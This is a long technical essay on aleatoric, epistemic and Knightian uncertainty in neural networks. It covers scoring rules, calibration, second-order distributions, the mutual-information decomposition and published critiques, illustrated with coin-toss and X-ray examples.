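# Aleatoric, Epistemic and Knightian Uncertainty, and Whether Neural Networks Can Represent Them

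## Three kinds of uncertainty and what a neural network outputs

A predictor is uncertain when it cannot tell which of several outcomes will occur. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually express this uncertainty as a probability, but the same probability can have different causes. The outcome may be a matter of chance, the predictor may lack information, or there may be no sound basis for any probability. A sensible person might answer "50%" to each of the three questions below, which illustrate these differences.

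*Aleatoric* uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a person who watches a fair coin for as long as they like and is still exactly 50% certain that the next toss will land heads.

For a coin of unknown bias, the predicted probability of heads is again 50%, because the predictor has no reason to favour either side, but a few hundred tosses would reveal the bias. The part of the uncertainty that those tosses would remove is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from the predictor's ignorance. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) gives an example that involves no chance, which is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader may be as unsure of this as of a coin toss, but a dictionary settles it.

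*Knightian* uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that no well-founded probability can express. One example is whether anyone will spray sunlight-reflecting particles into the stratosphere on a planetary scale before 2040, since there are no earlier cases to count and the century can't be repeated. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) includes this among its sample questions about events with no defensible base rate, and it allows "cannot be determined" as an answer besides yes and no. Knightian uncertainty covers *ambiguity*, where the possible outcomes are listed but their probabilities are unknown, and *unawareness*, where some outcomes are missing from the list. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for advanced AI, similarly distinguishes Knight's enumerable events from events that nobody has yet conceived.

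Whether the coin of unknown bias involves ambiguity depends on what the predictor knows about where it came from. If the predictor knows that the coin came from a box in which every bias between 0 and 1 is equally common, the predictor has a well-founded distribution over biases, and there is no ambiguity. If nobody knows how the box was filled, there is ambiguity as well as ignorance, at least until some tosses come in. The word "Knightian" can blur this distinction. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025), for instance, treats it as another name for epistemic uncertainty. From here on, the coin of unknown bias always comes from the box with the known contents.

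### From an input to a probability

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of predicting from an X-ray scan whether a bone will need a cast. The scan enters the network as an array of numbers. Layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions turn that array into one score for each class. A final step, the softmax function, raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2 for "cast" and 0 for "no cast" become 88% and 12%. Equal scores become 50% each, whether both are 1 or 10.

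The resulting list of probabilities is the *predictive distribution*. The designers fix the classes before training, and the softmax function divides all the probability among those classes, so an outcome the designers left out gets no probability.

Language models work the same way, with fragments of text (tokens) as the classes and the preceding text as the input. When such a model is asked whether an event will happen, the probability it gives to the token "yes" is the probability that "yes" comes next in the text. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) warns against reading it as the probability that the event will happen, which is a different quantity even when the two numbers are equal.

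### Scoring a probability

During training, a loss function compares the predictive distribution with the actual outcome, and an algorithm changes the weights to lower the loss. Classifiers are usually trained with *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the actual outcome. The loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the network assigned the right class a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 if it assigned 0.1.

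Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and a predictor that gives heads the probability *q* on every toss. The average log loss is

−(0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)).

The average log loss is 0.693 at *q* = 0.5, 0.765 at *q* = 0.9, and 0.611 at the true probability, *q* = 0.7, where it is lowest. A loss whose average is always lowest at the true probability is called a *proper scoring rule*. Log loss and squared error are both proper. The plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails) is not, because for the same coin it averages 0.42 when the stated probability is 0.7 and only 0.30 when it is 1.

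The 0.611 that remains at the best possible answer is the *entropy* of the coin, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

A coin with two heads has entropy 0, and a fair coin has entropy ln 2 = 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes. A prediction of 50% also has a log loss of 0.693, whichever way the coin lands. The loss is the same whether the 50% came from knowing that a coin is fair, not knowing a coin's bias, or guessing about the stratosphere.

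A model is *calibrated* if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 50%, the event occurs in half, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a useful check because networks can be very confident and wrong, but it does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues show this with two versions of the X-ray case. In both, a model outputs 50% for a large group of scans. In the first version, every scan is ambiguous, and the patient really has a 50% chance of needing a cast given the image. In the second, half the scans clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it is not, but the model cannot distinguish them. The model is calibrated in both versions because half the group needs a cast, although its uncertainty is purely aleatoric in the first and purely epistemic in the second.

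Adding more scans with a single label each will not distinguish the two versions, but adding a second, independent label to each scan will. Two doctors will disagree on about half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear-cut ones. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) builds on the same fact, and proves that a stronger form of calibration, one that also covers the model's ignorance, amounts to ordinary calibration over pairs of answers. This requires a second answer, though, and Ahdritz and colleagues concede that many health outcomes happen only once per patient. A second answer is even harder to get for an event without precedent.

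### Probabilities of probabilities

A model can record the cause of a 50% prediction by outputting more than one number. A *second-order distribution* is a probability distribution over possible predictive distributions. For a coin, it is a distribution over the coin's possible biases. The coin known to be fair gets a distribution with all its weight on a bias of 1/2. The coin from the box gets a flat distribution over every bias from 0 to 1. Both distributions have an average of 1/2, so averaging the possible biases into one prediction for the next toss removes the difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the epistemic uncertainty as "averaged out" at that step.

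The difference reappears when the prediction covers several tosses. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares two agents who both put the probability of tails on the next toss at 1/3. The first believes the coin lands tails a third of the time. The second believes the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. The first agent's probability of ten tails in a row is about 1 in 59,000, while the second's is still 1/3.

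Ordinary classifiers don't output such joint predictions. According to *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), one can produce them by multiplying the separate predictions, but that treats every coin as though its bias were already known. A network has to be designed to give a second-order distribution, for example by training several networks or putting a distribution over the weights.

### Two tests for representing uncertainty

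A network can output a number labelled "epistemic uncertainty" that has little to do with its ignorance. "Represent" therefore needs a stricter meaning than "produce a figure for". A network represents a kind of uncertainty if its output passes two tests:

- *Separation*: the output differs between cases that differ only in that kind of uncertainty.
- *Tracking*: the output grows when the true quantity grows, and shrinks when it shrinks.

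The answer "50%" alone fails the test of separation for all three kinds of uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, suppose the coin from the box happens to be fair. It differs from the coin known to be fair only in what the predictor knows, and both get 50%. For Knightian uncertainty, compare the box with known contents to a box that somebody filled by an unknown method. A coin from either box gets 50%, but only the first box provides a sound basis for a probability distribution. The geoengineering question also gets 50%, with even less basis than the second box.

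A single probability can also fail to show aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose one coin from the box is fair and another lands heads on nearly every toss. The predictor knows equally little about each and answers 50% for both, although chance plays a large part in one toss and almost none in the other. This last failure is more forgivable, since the coins look alike and no output could distinguish them before the first toss. When the predictor knows the biases, a single probability separates degrees of chance well enough, with 50% for the fair coin and 90% for one that lands heads nine times in ten.

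People use 50% just as loosely. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, trace an excess of 50% answers in surveys to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which respondents use to mean that they do not know. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether each figure was a good estimate or meant that they did not know. Respondents said they meant "don't know" more often for 50% than for other figures. The "don't know" figures also correlated more weakly with age and disease, which suggests that respondents were right that they had little basis for them.

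A second-order distribution distinguishes the coin known to be fair from the coin in the box. It can also pass the tracking test. Before any toss, the flat distribution over biases has a standard deviation of 0.29. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the standard deviation has fallen to 0.05, while the average prediction is still 50%.

It is less useful for Knightian uncertainty, because a flat distribution for the geoengineering question is the same as one for the coin from the box. *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an alternative called a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions with none preferred to the others. A coin known to be fair then gets the single value 0.5, while a coin whose chance of heads is completely unknown gets the whole interval from 0 to 1. Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the difference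 already shows in how much a probability changes with new evidence, since one more head barely changes a 50% estimate based on a hundred tosses. That reply is reasonable for coins, but it helps less when no comparable evidence will arrive.

The true amounts of each kind of uncertainty in real data are unknown, so de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, test networks by changing one kind at a time. They retrain networks on between 1% and 100% of the training data, which should change epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty alone. They also swap a growing share of the labels at random, which should do the reverse. Their "consistency" condition is similar to tracking. Their "orthogonality" condition, which is related to separation but stricter, requires the estimate of one kind to stay the same when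 only the other kind changes. They need both conditions because a measure of total uncertainty rises with either kind, so it could meet the consistency condition for both without distinguishing them.

A network that outputs separate numbers for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may not be measuring two different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that standard formulas produced highly correlated estimates of the two, and concluded that the estimates hardly capture separate things. De Jong and colleagues object that the true quantities may also be correlated, since noisy images are often unfamiliar too, and accurate estimates would then reflect that correlation. The objection seems right, so correlation alone is weak evidence that the estimates measure the same thing. Testing this requires varying one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed.

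### Why the cause matters for action

If someone must call a single coin toss now, it makes no difference why the probability is 50%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often use this argument to defend representing uncertainty with a single probability. But many decisions can wait, and then the best action depends on why the probability is 50%.

If the coin is known to be fair, the only question is whether the odds on offer are good enough to bet. A trial toss doesn't help, because the chance of calling the next one correctly stays at 1/2. With the coin from the box, a single trial toss raises that chance to 2/3 if one bets on the side that came up, so it makes sense to gather data first. De Jong and colleagues give an equivalent example for an image classifier. An unfamiliar but clearly visible object should go to a human or a better model, either of which may well recognize it.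 If something blocks the view of the object, a second opinion doesn't help and a new picture is needed.

No trial toss is available for the geoengineering question, so declining to bet becomes a serious option. Judging by probability alone, a predictor with one precise probability will always find at least one side of a bet acceptable, because if one side has a negative expected value, the other has a positive one. A predictor with an interval of probabilities can decline both sides. People disagree about whether this is wise or needlessly cautious, and defenders of precise probabilities argue that 50% is already the noncommittal answer to a yes-or-no question.

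## Aleatoric uncertainty: chance relative to what is known

A predictor receives information *x* about a case and predicts the outcome *y*. Among all cases with the same *x*, the frequencies of the outcomes form the true conditional distribution, *p*(*y*|*x*). Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of this distribution. Researchers usually measure it by entropy when the outcomes are classes, and by variance (the average squared distance from the mean) when they are numbers. The definition does not involve a network, its weights or its training data.

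The definition depends on what *x* contains. If each toss uses a new coin from the box in which every bias is equally common, earlier tosses give no information about the next one. The chance of heads is therefore 1/2, the entropy is 0.693, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If each coin's bias is printed on its rim and included in *x*, the coins behave exactly as before, but the entropy falls to 0.056 for a coin marked 99%, stays at 0.693 for a coin marked 50%, and averages 0.5 over the whole box.

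Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a classifier. In their example, two classes overlap when the input is a single measurement, and adding a second measurement separates them completely. An extra input can never raise the average aleatoric uncertainty, but it can raise the uncertainty in a single case, as when a patient who was 99% likely to be healthy gets a positive test result. A model with more inputs is also harder to fit and needs more data, so adding inputs tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty.

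### Hard cases for "irreducible"

A tossed coin obeys Newtonian mechanics, so Laplace's demon, an imagined being that knows the position and motion of every particle, could predict how it lands. Textbooks often call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible and give the coin toss as the standard example, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman have to make an exception for the demon.

Knowing which side of a coin starts facing up is enough to predict the toss with slightly better than 50% accuracy. A 2007 physics model by Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery predicts that a hand-tossed coin lands on its starting side about 51% of the time, because it wobbles and spends more of its flight with that side up. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction with 350,757 filmed tosses by 48 people. The coins landed on the starting side 178,079 times,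 or 50.8%. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, because the starting sides were mixed.

Adding the starting side to *x* thus moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.508, which lowers the entropy by only about 0.0001. The identity of the person tossing can matter more. Individual same-side rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, and at the top of that range the entropy is 0.673. The bias also faded with practice, so the number of earlier tosses belongs in *x* too. The participants knew the hypothesis, and Bartoš and colleagues thought it unlikely that any of them steered the coin but could not rule it out. If some did, a better-informed predictor could know that too, so the outcome would still not be pure chance.

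A harder case is a pseudo-random number generator, a program that computes a long, random-looking sequence from a short number called the seed. If *x* includes the program and the seed, every digit is certain and the entropy is 0. Suppose instead that a reader knows the program and has seen several hundred bits of output, but doesn't know the 128-bit seed. Almost certainly only one seed fits that output, so *p*(*y*|*x*) for the next bit is already close to 0 or 1. But finding the seed by trial could take 3 × 10³⁸ attempts, and cryptographers design generators so that nobody knows a practical shortcut. By the definition above, the reader is ignorant of something the evidence already settles, but in practice they can't predict the next bit better than by guessing.

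*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure suited to such cases, "time-bounded entropy", which defines randomness as whatever a program with a limited running time cannot predict. This has some appeal for neural networks, which also do a limited amount of computation per prediction. However, a faster computer could change uncertainty from aleatoric to epistemic without any change in the data.

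Quantum measurement is the best candidate for chance that no input can remove. If physicists prepare an electron with its spin pointing sideways and then measure whether it points up or down, they get "up" half the time, and quantum mechanics provides no further fact that would improve the prediction. Physicists disagree about whether such a fact exists. In Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of the theory, the exact positions of particles determine the result, but the theory also implies that nobody can know those positions well enough to beat the quantum probabilities. Either way, no real predictor can reduce the uncertainty. Very few of the things people ask neural networks to predict are like this, so "irreducible" uncertainty in their predictions is best read as "irreducible given these inputs".

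### Whether the label is a modelling choice

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines the two kinds of uncertainty relative to the person building the model. It uses "aleatory", the usual word for aleatoric in engineering risk. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another. For example, an analyst with only a record of results treats a coin toss as chance, while one with a high-speed camera can treat part of the uncertainty as missing information.

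They still think the labels matter, because epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other, and a model that treats this uncertainty as chance will leave out the dependence. Suppose two beams come from one batch of steel, which is equally likely to be good (each beam fails with probability 1%) or bad (19%). Each beam then has a 10% chance of failing. An engineer who treats the two failures as independent will calculate a 1% chance that both beams fail, but the correct figure is 1.8%.

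In a review of methods for assessing earthquake hazards, the National Academies objected that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which models the analyst selects, and asked whether users need to distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty at all.

Aleatoric uncertainty is relative to the stated input, but this does not seem to make it arbitrary, because the label becomes definite once the analyst fixes the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman define the setting by the inputs, the possible outcomes, the hypotheses that the model can express, and the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. The joint distribution matters because the chance that a patient with a given X-ray needs a cast may differ between a sports clinic and a nursing home. With the inputs and the population fixed, *p*(*y*|*x*) has one value, whatever anybody calls its spread.

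Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model class as well as the inputs. This applies to the uncertainty estimates that models produce, but not to the entropy of *p*(*y*|*x*), because replacing a complex network with a simple one does not change how often patients need casts. If the simple network cannot express the true probabilities, Hüllermeier and Waegeman count the resulting error as epistemic.

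Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many things. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) quotes a 2025 complaint by Bickford-Smith and colleagues that researchers want the pair to cover a model's own uncertainty, its response to more data, its accuracy and the dispersion of the data. Here, aleatoric uncertainty means only the dispersion of the data.

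### How training can find the true probabilities

Log loss favours the true probability for a single coin, and a classifier in effect faces a different coin for every input. If the true distribution for an input is *p* and the network predicts *q*, the average log loss splits into two parts:

average log loss = *H*(*p*) + Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

The first part is the aleatoric uncertainty, which no choice of weights can lower. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the average loss of 0.765 at a prediction of 90% is the sum of the coin's entropy, 0.611, and the divergence, 0.154.

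The training algorithm reduces that penalty without access to *p*. Suppose the network gives "cast" the probability *q* on a group of scans that look alike to it. Each scan labelled "cast" pushes the score for "cast" up in proportion to 1 − *q*, and each scan labelled "no cast" pushes it down in proportion to *q*. If 70% of these patients needed a cast, the pushes cancel when 0.7(1 − *q*) = 0.3*q*, which gives *q* = 0.7. The network learns this value from the mix of labels on similar scans, since no single label contains it.

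This works only if there is enough data for the mix of labels to match the true probabilities, the network has enough capacity to give different inputs different probabilities, and the algorithm finds the minimum.

When the outcome is a number, such as the distance to an object in a photograph, the network needs two outputs for each input: a predicted mean μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). If the errors follow a bell curve, the log loss is, apart from a constant,

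(*y* − μ(*x*))² / (2σ²(*x*)) + ½ ln σ²(*x*).

The first term reduces the penalty for a large error when the network predicts a large variance. The second term grows with the predicted variance, so the network can't minimize its loss just by predicting a large variance for every input. Suppose the squared error on some kind of input averages 4. The average loss is 2.00 if the network predicts a variance of 1, 1.19 if it predicts 4, and 1.51 if it predicts 16. The loss is lowest at 4, the true average, and the network learns this value without any labels for the noise. Kendall and Gal made this method popular in computer vision in 2017. The network learns the squared error around its own prediction, so a predicted mean that is consistently wrong inflates the noise estimate.

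### Human disagreement as a yardstick

Nobody knows the true *p*(*y*|*x*) for a real photograph, so researchers often use the share of people who choose each label instead. The best-known data set of this kind is CIFAR-10H, from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019). It adds human labels to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. According to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), it contains more than 511,000 judgments, 47 to 63 per image. Ahdritz and colleagues treat the label shares as the true distribution and find an average entropy of 0.17, about that of a 96-to-4 split between two classes.

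Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image classifiers from three families on CIFAR-10's ordinary labels, one per image. They compared the entropy of each network's predictions with the entropy of the human votes. The predictions tended to be more uncertain for images that people disagreed about, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation was between 0.24 and 0.35, where 1 would mean that a network and the annotators ordered the images identically and 0 that the two orderings were unrelated.

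Singh and Pakrashi put more emphasis on the finding that, on 50.4% of the images, all eight networks chose the same class while the annotators divided. This overstates the gap, because a single dissenter makes an image "divided", and each image had about 51 annotators but only eight networks. If every voter, human or machine, had an independent 2% chance of giving a stray answer, 51 voters would be unanimous on 36% of images and eight voters on 85%. The observed figures were 35.7% for the annotators and 83.5% for the networks. The correlations are better evidence, although sampling noise in the 51 or so votes also affects them when almost everyone agrees.

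Singh and Pakrashi attribute the weak match to training on single labels, which they argue gives a network no signal about ambiguity. That isn't quite right in general, because single labels are enough to teach a network the 70% in the X-ray example if each label is a random draw from *p*(*y*|*x*). A majority vote is not a random draw. If 60% of people see a cat, the majority label is always "cat", and a network trained on such labels should predict "cat" with near-certainty.

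Their second data set consists of faces that up to ten people had labelled by emotion. Although the networks trained on the majority labels, the correlations were higher, from about 0.41 to 0.55. But people disagree far more about emotions than about trucks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) gets a closer match to human uncertainty by changing only the labels. It uses CIFAR-S, a data set whose annotators gave probabilities for up to two likely classes per image. Networks trained on the full human distributions had low confidence on the images that people found uncertain. The match was worse when the same kinds of network trained on only the most popular class. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar effect from adjusting networks after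 training. On CIFAR-10H, networks adjusted to voted labels had a calibration error of 4–5% against the human distributions, while methods that accounted for the ambiguity brought it below 2%. Much of the poor match therefore seems to come from the labels that networks train on, which can be fixed where several labels per image exist.

Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of chance because it captures total uncertainty, including the annotators' ignorance, as Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) acknowledge in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*. They assume that this ignorance is small for everyday objects, which is reasonable for cats and trucks. The same assumption would be much less reasonable for X-rays, where two doctors may disagree because one has had less training.

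### When data are limited

Training sets are finite, so a network's estimate of chance has some epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind varies by chance, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records, and a longer record would improve the estimate.

A network's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty can be too high or too low. A network with enough weights can memorize the one label attached to each training image and give it a probability near 1. This drives the training loss towards 0 even if the true entropy is 0.611, and the network may then understate the role of chance on similar new images.

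A careful predictor with little data errs the other way, by overstating aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a coin from the box with the known contents always lands heads, so its aleatoric uncertainty is 0. After *n* heads in a row, the best estimate of the probability of heads on the next toss is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The entropy of that prediction is 0.637 after one toss, 0.287 after ten and 0.055 after a hundred, and all of it comes from not knowing the coin's bias. But the prediction after ten tosses is 92%, and someone who knew for certain that a coin lands heads eleven times in twelve would predict the same.

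## Epistemic uncertainty: ignorance, and which data would remove it

Both predictors give 92%, but the one who has seen ten heads is averaging over many candidate probabilities, while the one who knows the coin's bias has only one. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty therefore compares the entropy of the averaged prediction with the entropies of the candidates.

Suppose two equally credible networks each give a probability that a patient needs a cast. The entropy of their averaged prediction counts as total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies counts as aleatoric uncertainty, because that much would remain, on average, even if someone revealed which network was right. The rest is the *mutual-information term*, which counts as epistemic uncertainty:

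entropy of the average = average entropy + mutual-information term.

Here is the split for two pairs of predictions that both average 0.5:

| The two predictions | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual-information term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

Learning which of the two networks is right doesn't change the prediction if both predict 0.5. If they predict 0.01 and 0.99, it removes most of the uncertainty about the outcome, with an expected drop in entropy of 0.637 nats.

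For the coin from the box, the candidates are all the biases between 0 and 1. Their average entropy is 0.5, which leaves 0.193 for the mutual-information term. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the term falls to about 0.005, although the predicted probability of heads is still 50%.

A similar split works for numerical outcomes, with variance instead of entropy. If two networks place a car at 10 and 14 metres, each with a variance of 1, the average variance (1) counts as aleatoric and the variance of the two means (4) counts as epistemic.

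### When more training data cannot help

Textbooks usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Kendall and Gal's (2017) much-cited definition is uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data". In the preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that this definition and the mutual-information term can contradict each other.

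In the proof's example, the input *X* is either 0 or 1, and a fair coin has set a hidden bit *J* to 0 or 1. At *X* = 0, each label is a new coin flip, independent of *J*, and at *X* = 1 the label equals *J*. All the training inputs are at *X* = 0, and the task is to predict the label at *X* = 1. A drug trial would have this structure if it enrolled only adults, who respond at random, while children either all respond or none do.

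Any particular sequence of *n* training labels has probability (1/2)ⁿ whether *J* is 0 or 1. The labels are therefore no evidence about *J*, and a predictor that starts at 50% is still at 50% after a billion examples. But a single label at *X* = 1 reveals *J* and leaves no uncertainty.

The mutual-information term for this prediction is 0.693, because each candidate (*J* = 0 or *J* = 1) has entropy 0 and their average has entropy 0.693. The standard measure therefore counts all of the uncertainty as epistemic, but under the textbook definition none of it is, because more training data would not reduce it. The uncertainty is not aleatoric either, because someone who knew *J* would have no uncertainty about the prediction.

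Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data the predictor can collect. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains once the hidden facts, such as *J* or a coin's bias, are known. Unlimited data from the same source removes "sample-reducible" epistemic uncertainty. Only data from a different source removes "mechanism-reducible" epistemic uncertainty. The four cases below all get a prediction of 50%:

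| Case | Aleatoric | Removable by more of the same data | Removable only by different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin from the box | 0.500 on average | 0.193 | 0 |
| Hidden bit | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Hidden bit, with labels at *X* = 1 wrong 10% of the time | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 |

In the last case, one label at *X* = 1 lowers the 0.368 to 0.146 on average. By Young's bound, at most about 0.006 remains after ten such labels.

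Real training sets seldom miss a region entirely, so more of the same data usually does help eventually, but it can take a great many examples. If one training input in a million is at *X* = 1, the bound implies that at least a quarter of the 0.368 remains after 780,000 examples.

New data can even create epistemic uncertainty. Suppose *J* and the label are independent coin flips, and a sensor then reports whether they match. Before the report, knowing *J* doesn't help predict the label, so the mutual-information term is 0. After the report, anyone who learns *J* can work out the label, so the term is 0.693. Total entropy stays at 0.693, but relative to *J*, all of it has changed from aleatoric to epistemic.

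Most researchers would probably object that they don't hold the textbook definition literally, and that by "reducible" they mean reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young replies that this makes reducibility depend on how the data are collected, and that researchers still use the literal definition in practice. Active-learning systems, which choose examples for people to label, often respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same distribution. Researchers also validate new estimators of epistemic uncertainty by showing that the estimates shrink as the training set grows, and one widely used method builds this shrinking into its formula.

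The reply is a good criticism of those practices, but it does not refute the weaker definition. If epistemic uncertainty is whatever *some* further information would remove, uncertainty about the hidden bit is plainly epistemic. Young credits earlier writers with separating the source of uncertainty from its reducibility. In practice, a single number for epistemic uncertainty does not show whether to collect more of the same kind of data or a different kind.

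As with the X-ray scans, calibration does not reveal the difference. For an event without precedent, the one useful label may not exist until the event happens. The predictor in this example also has the advantage of knowing that a fair coin set the hidden bit.

### Does the mutual-information term measure ignorance?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that the mutual-information term lacks some properties that a measure of ignorance should have. One missing property is that the measure should be highest when every bias is equally plausible. The term is only 0.193 in that case, but it is 0.693 for a predictor split evenly between "always heads" and "always tails". That predictor seems to know more, having ruled out every bias in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the term measures conflict between hypotheses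 rather than ignorance.

They also want the measure to stay the same when a belief shifts without changing shape. But the term is 0.027 for a belief spread evenly over biases from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.047 for one spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.

The further claim that the term can fall when a belief spreads out around the same average seems mistaken. The example given for it compares beliefs with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5. If the average is held fixed, spreading a belief out can only lower the average entropy, because entropy is concave, so the term can only rise.

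The first two properties are less of a problem than they look if the aim is to predict the next toss. Learning which coin is on the table removes all the uncertainty about that toss for the predictor split between two extremes, but much less of it for the predictor with a flat belief. The mutual-information term correctly measures that difference, though it doesn't measure how many hypotheses are left.

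Their criticism of the aleatoric term is harder to answer. That term averages entropy over the learner's beliefs, so it changes with the learner's ignorance. After ten tosses of the coin that always lands heads, the formula splits the remaining entropy of 0.287 into 0.252 aleatoric and 0.035 epistemic. The 0.252 is the correct average for all coins from the box that start with ten heads, but the true figure for this coin is 0. All of the remaining entropy is therefore ignorance, and the formula counts almost nine-tenths of it as aleatoric.

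Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. A learner who knows nothing should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If those two maximums are equal, the formula makes aleatoric uncertainty 0, even when chance plays a large part. De Jong and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that the epistemic estimate must be 0 when the aleatoric estimate is at its maximum. A photograph that is both unreadable and unfamiliar therefore can't get high estimates of both kinds of uncertainty.

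Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, treat such problems as a sign that researchers use incompatible definitions, and list nine schools of thought. The predictor split between "always heads" and "always tails" has maximal epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement between candidates, but close to minimal if it means the number of candidates left. A third school measures it by distance from the training data, which gives no fixed answer in this case.

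They find a similar conflict over the error from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. No amount of data removes this error, so some researchers call it aleatoric, while others, including Hüllermeier and Waegeman, call it epistemic. Their newest example is a chatbot that gets an unclear question. The chatbot's uncertainty about the right answer may be irreducible given the conversation so far, but a follow-up question could remove it.

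Kirchhof and colleagues recommend that researchers name the source of the uncertainty and the task instead of forcing all uncertainty into two categories. This is sensible, although the conflicts are more about labels than facts. Everyone can agree that the fitted line needs a better model and the chatbot needs a better input, and that more training examples of the same kind would help neither.

### Starting from a decision

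Bickford Smith and colleagues propose a replacement for the overloaded terms in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025). They start with a decision and a loss function, and define uncertainty as the loss a predictor expects from the best available action. The same beliefs can therefore have different amounts of uncertainty under different loss functions. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.611 under log loss, 0.21 under squared error, and 0.30 if the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one.

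The reducible part is how much we expect this uncertainty to fall after unlimited new data. Its size depends on the loss, how the model learns, and the policy for collecting data. In Young's example, it is 0 under a policy that samples only at *X* = 0 and 0.693 under one that samples at *X* = 1, so the two accounts agree.

On this view the mutual-information term is an estimate of the long-run fall in entropy, and it can be a poor one. After ten heads from the coin that always lands heads, the term is 0.035, while unlimited tosses would lower the entropy by the full 0.287. The estimate is too low because it relies on the model's predictions of future tosses, which still include quite a few tails. In simulations with simple models, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that this kind of error was large for small data sets and shrank as data accumulated.

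Their results also help explain why the term is still useful in active learning. It was better than plain predictive entropy for choosing examples to label, even where it was the worse estimate of the long-run fall. They suggest that it better tracks how much the next few labels will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which matters more when the labelling budget is small.

The replacement is clearer than the old pair of terms but no easier to measure. Nobody has unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues advise estimating how much a limited batch would help instead. This usually requires using the model to simulate the new data. The simulated data are least reliable where the model has learned little, including for events unlike anything in its training data.

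### How closely the two estimates move together

If a network's aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things, they should not be much more correlated than the true quantities are. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh applied the entropy decomposition to twelve methods that produce second-order distributions. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On the smaller CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve.

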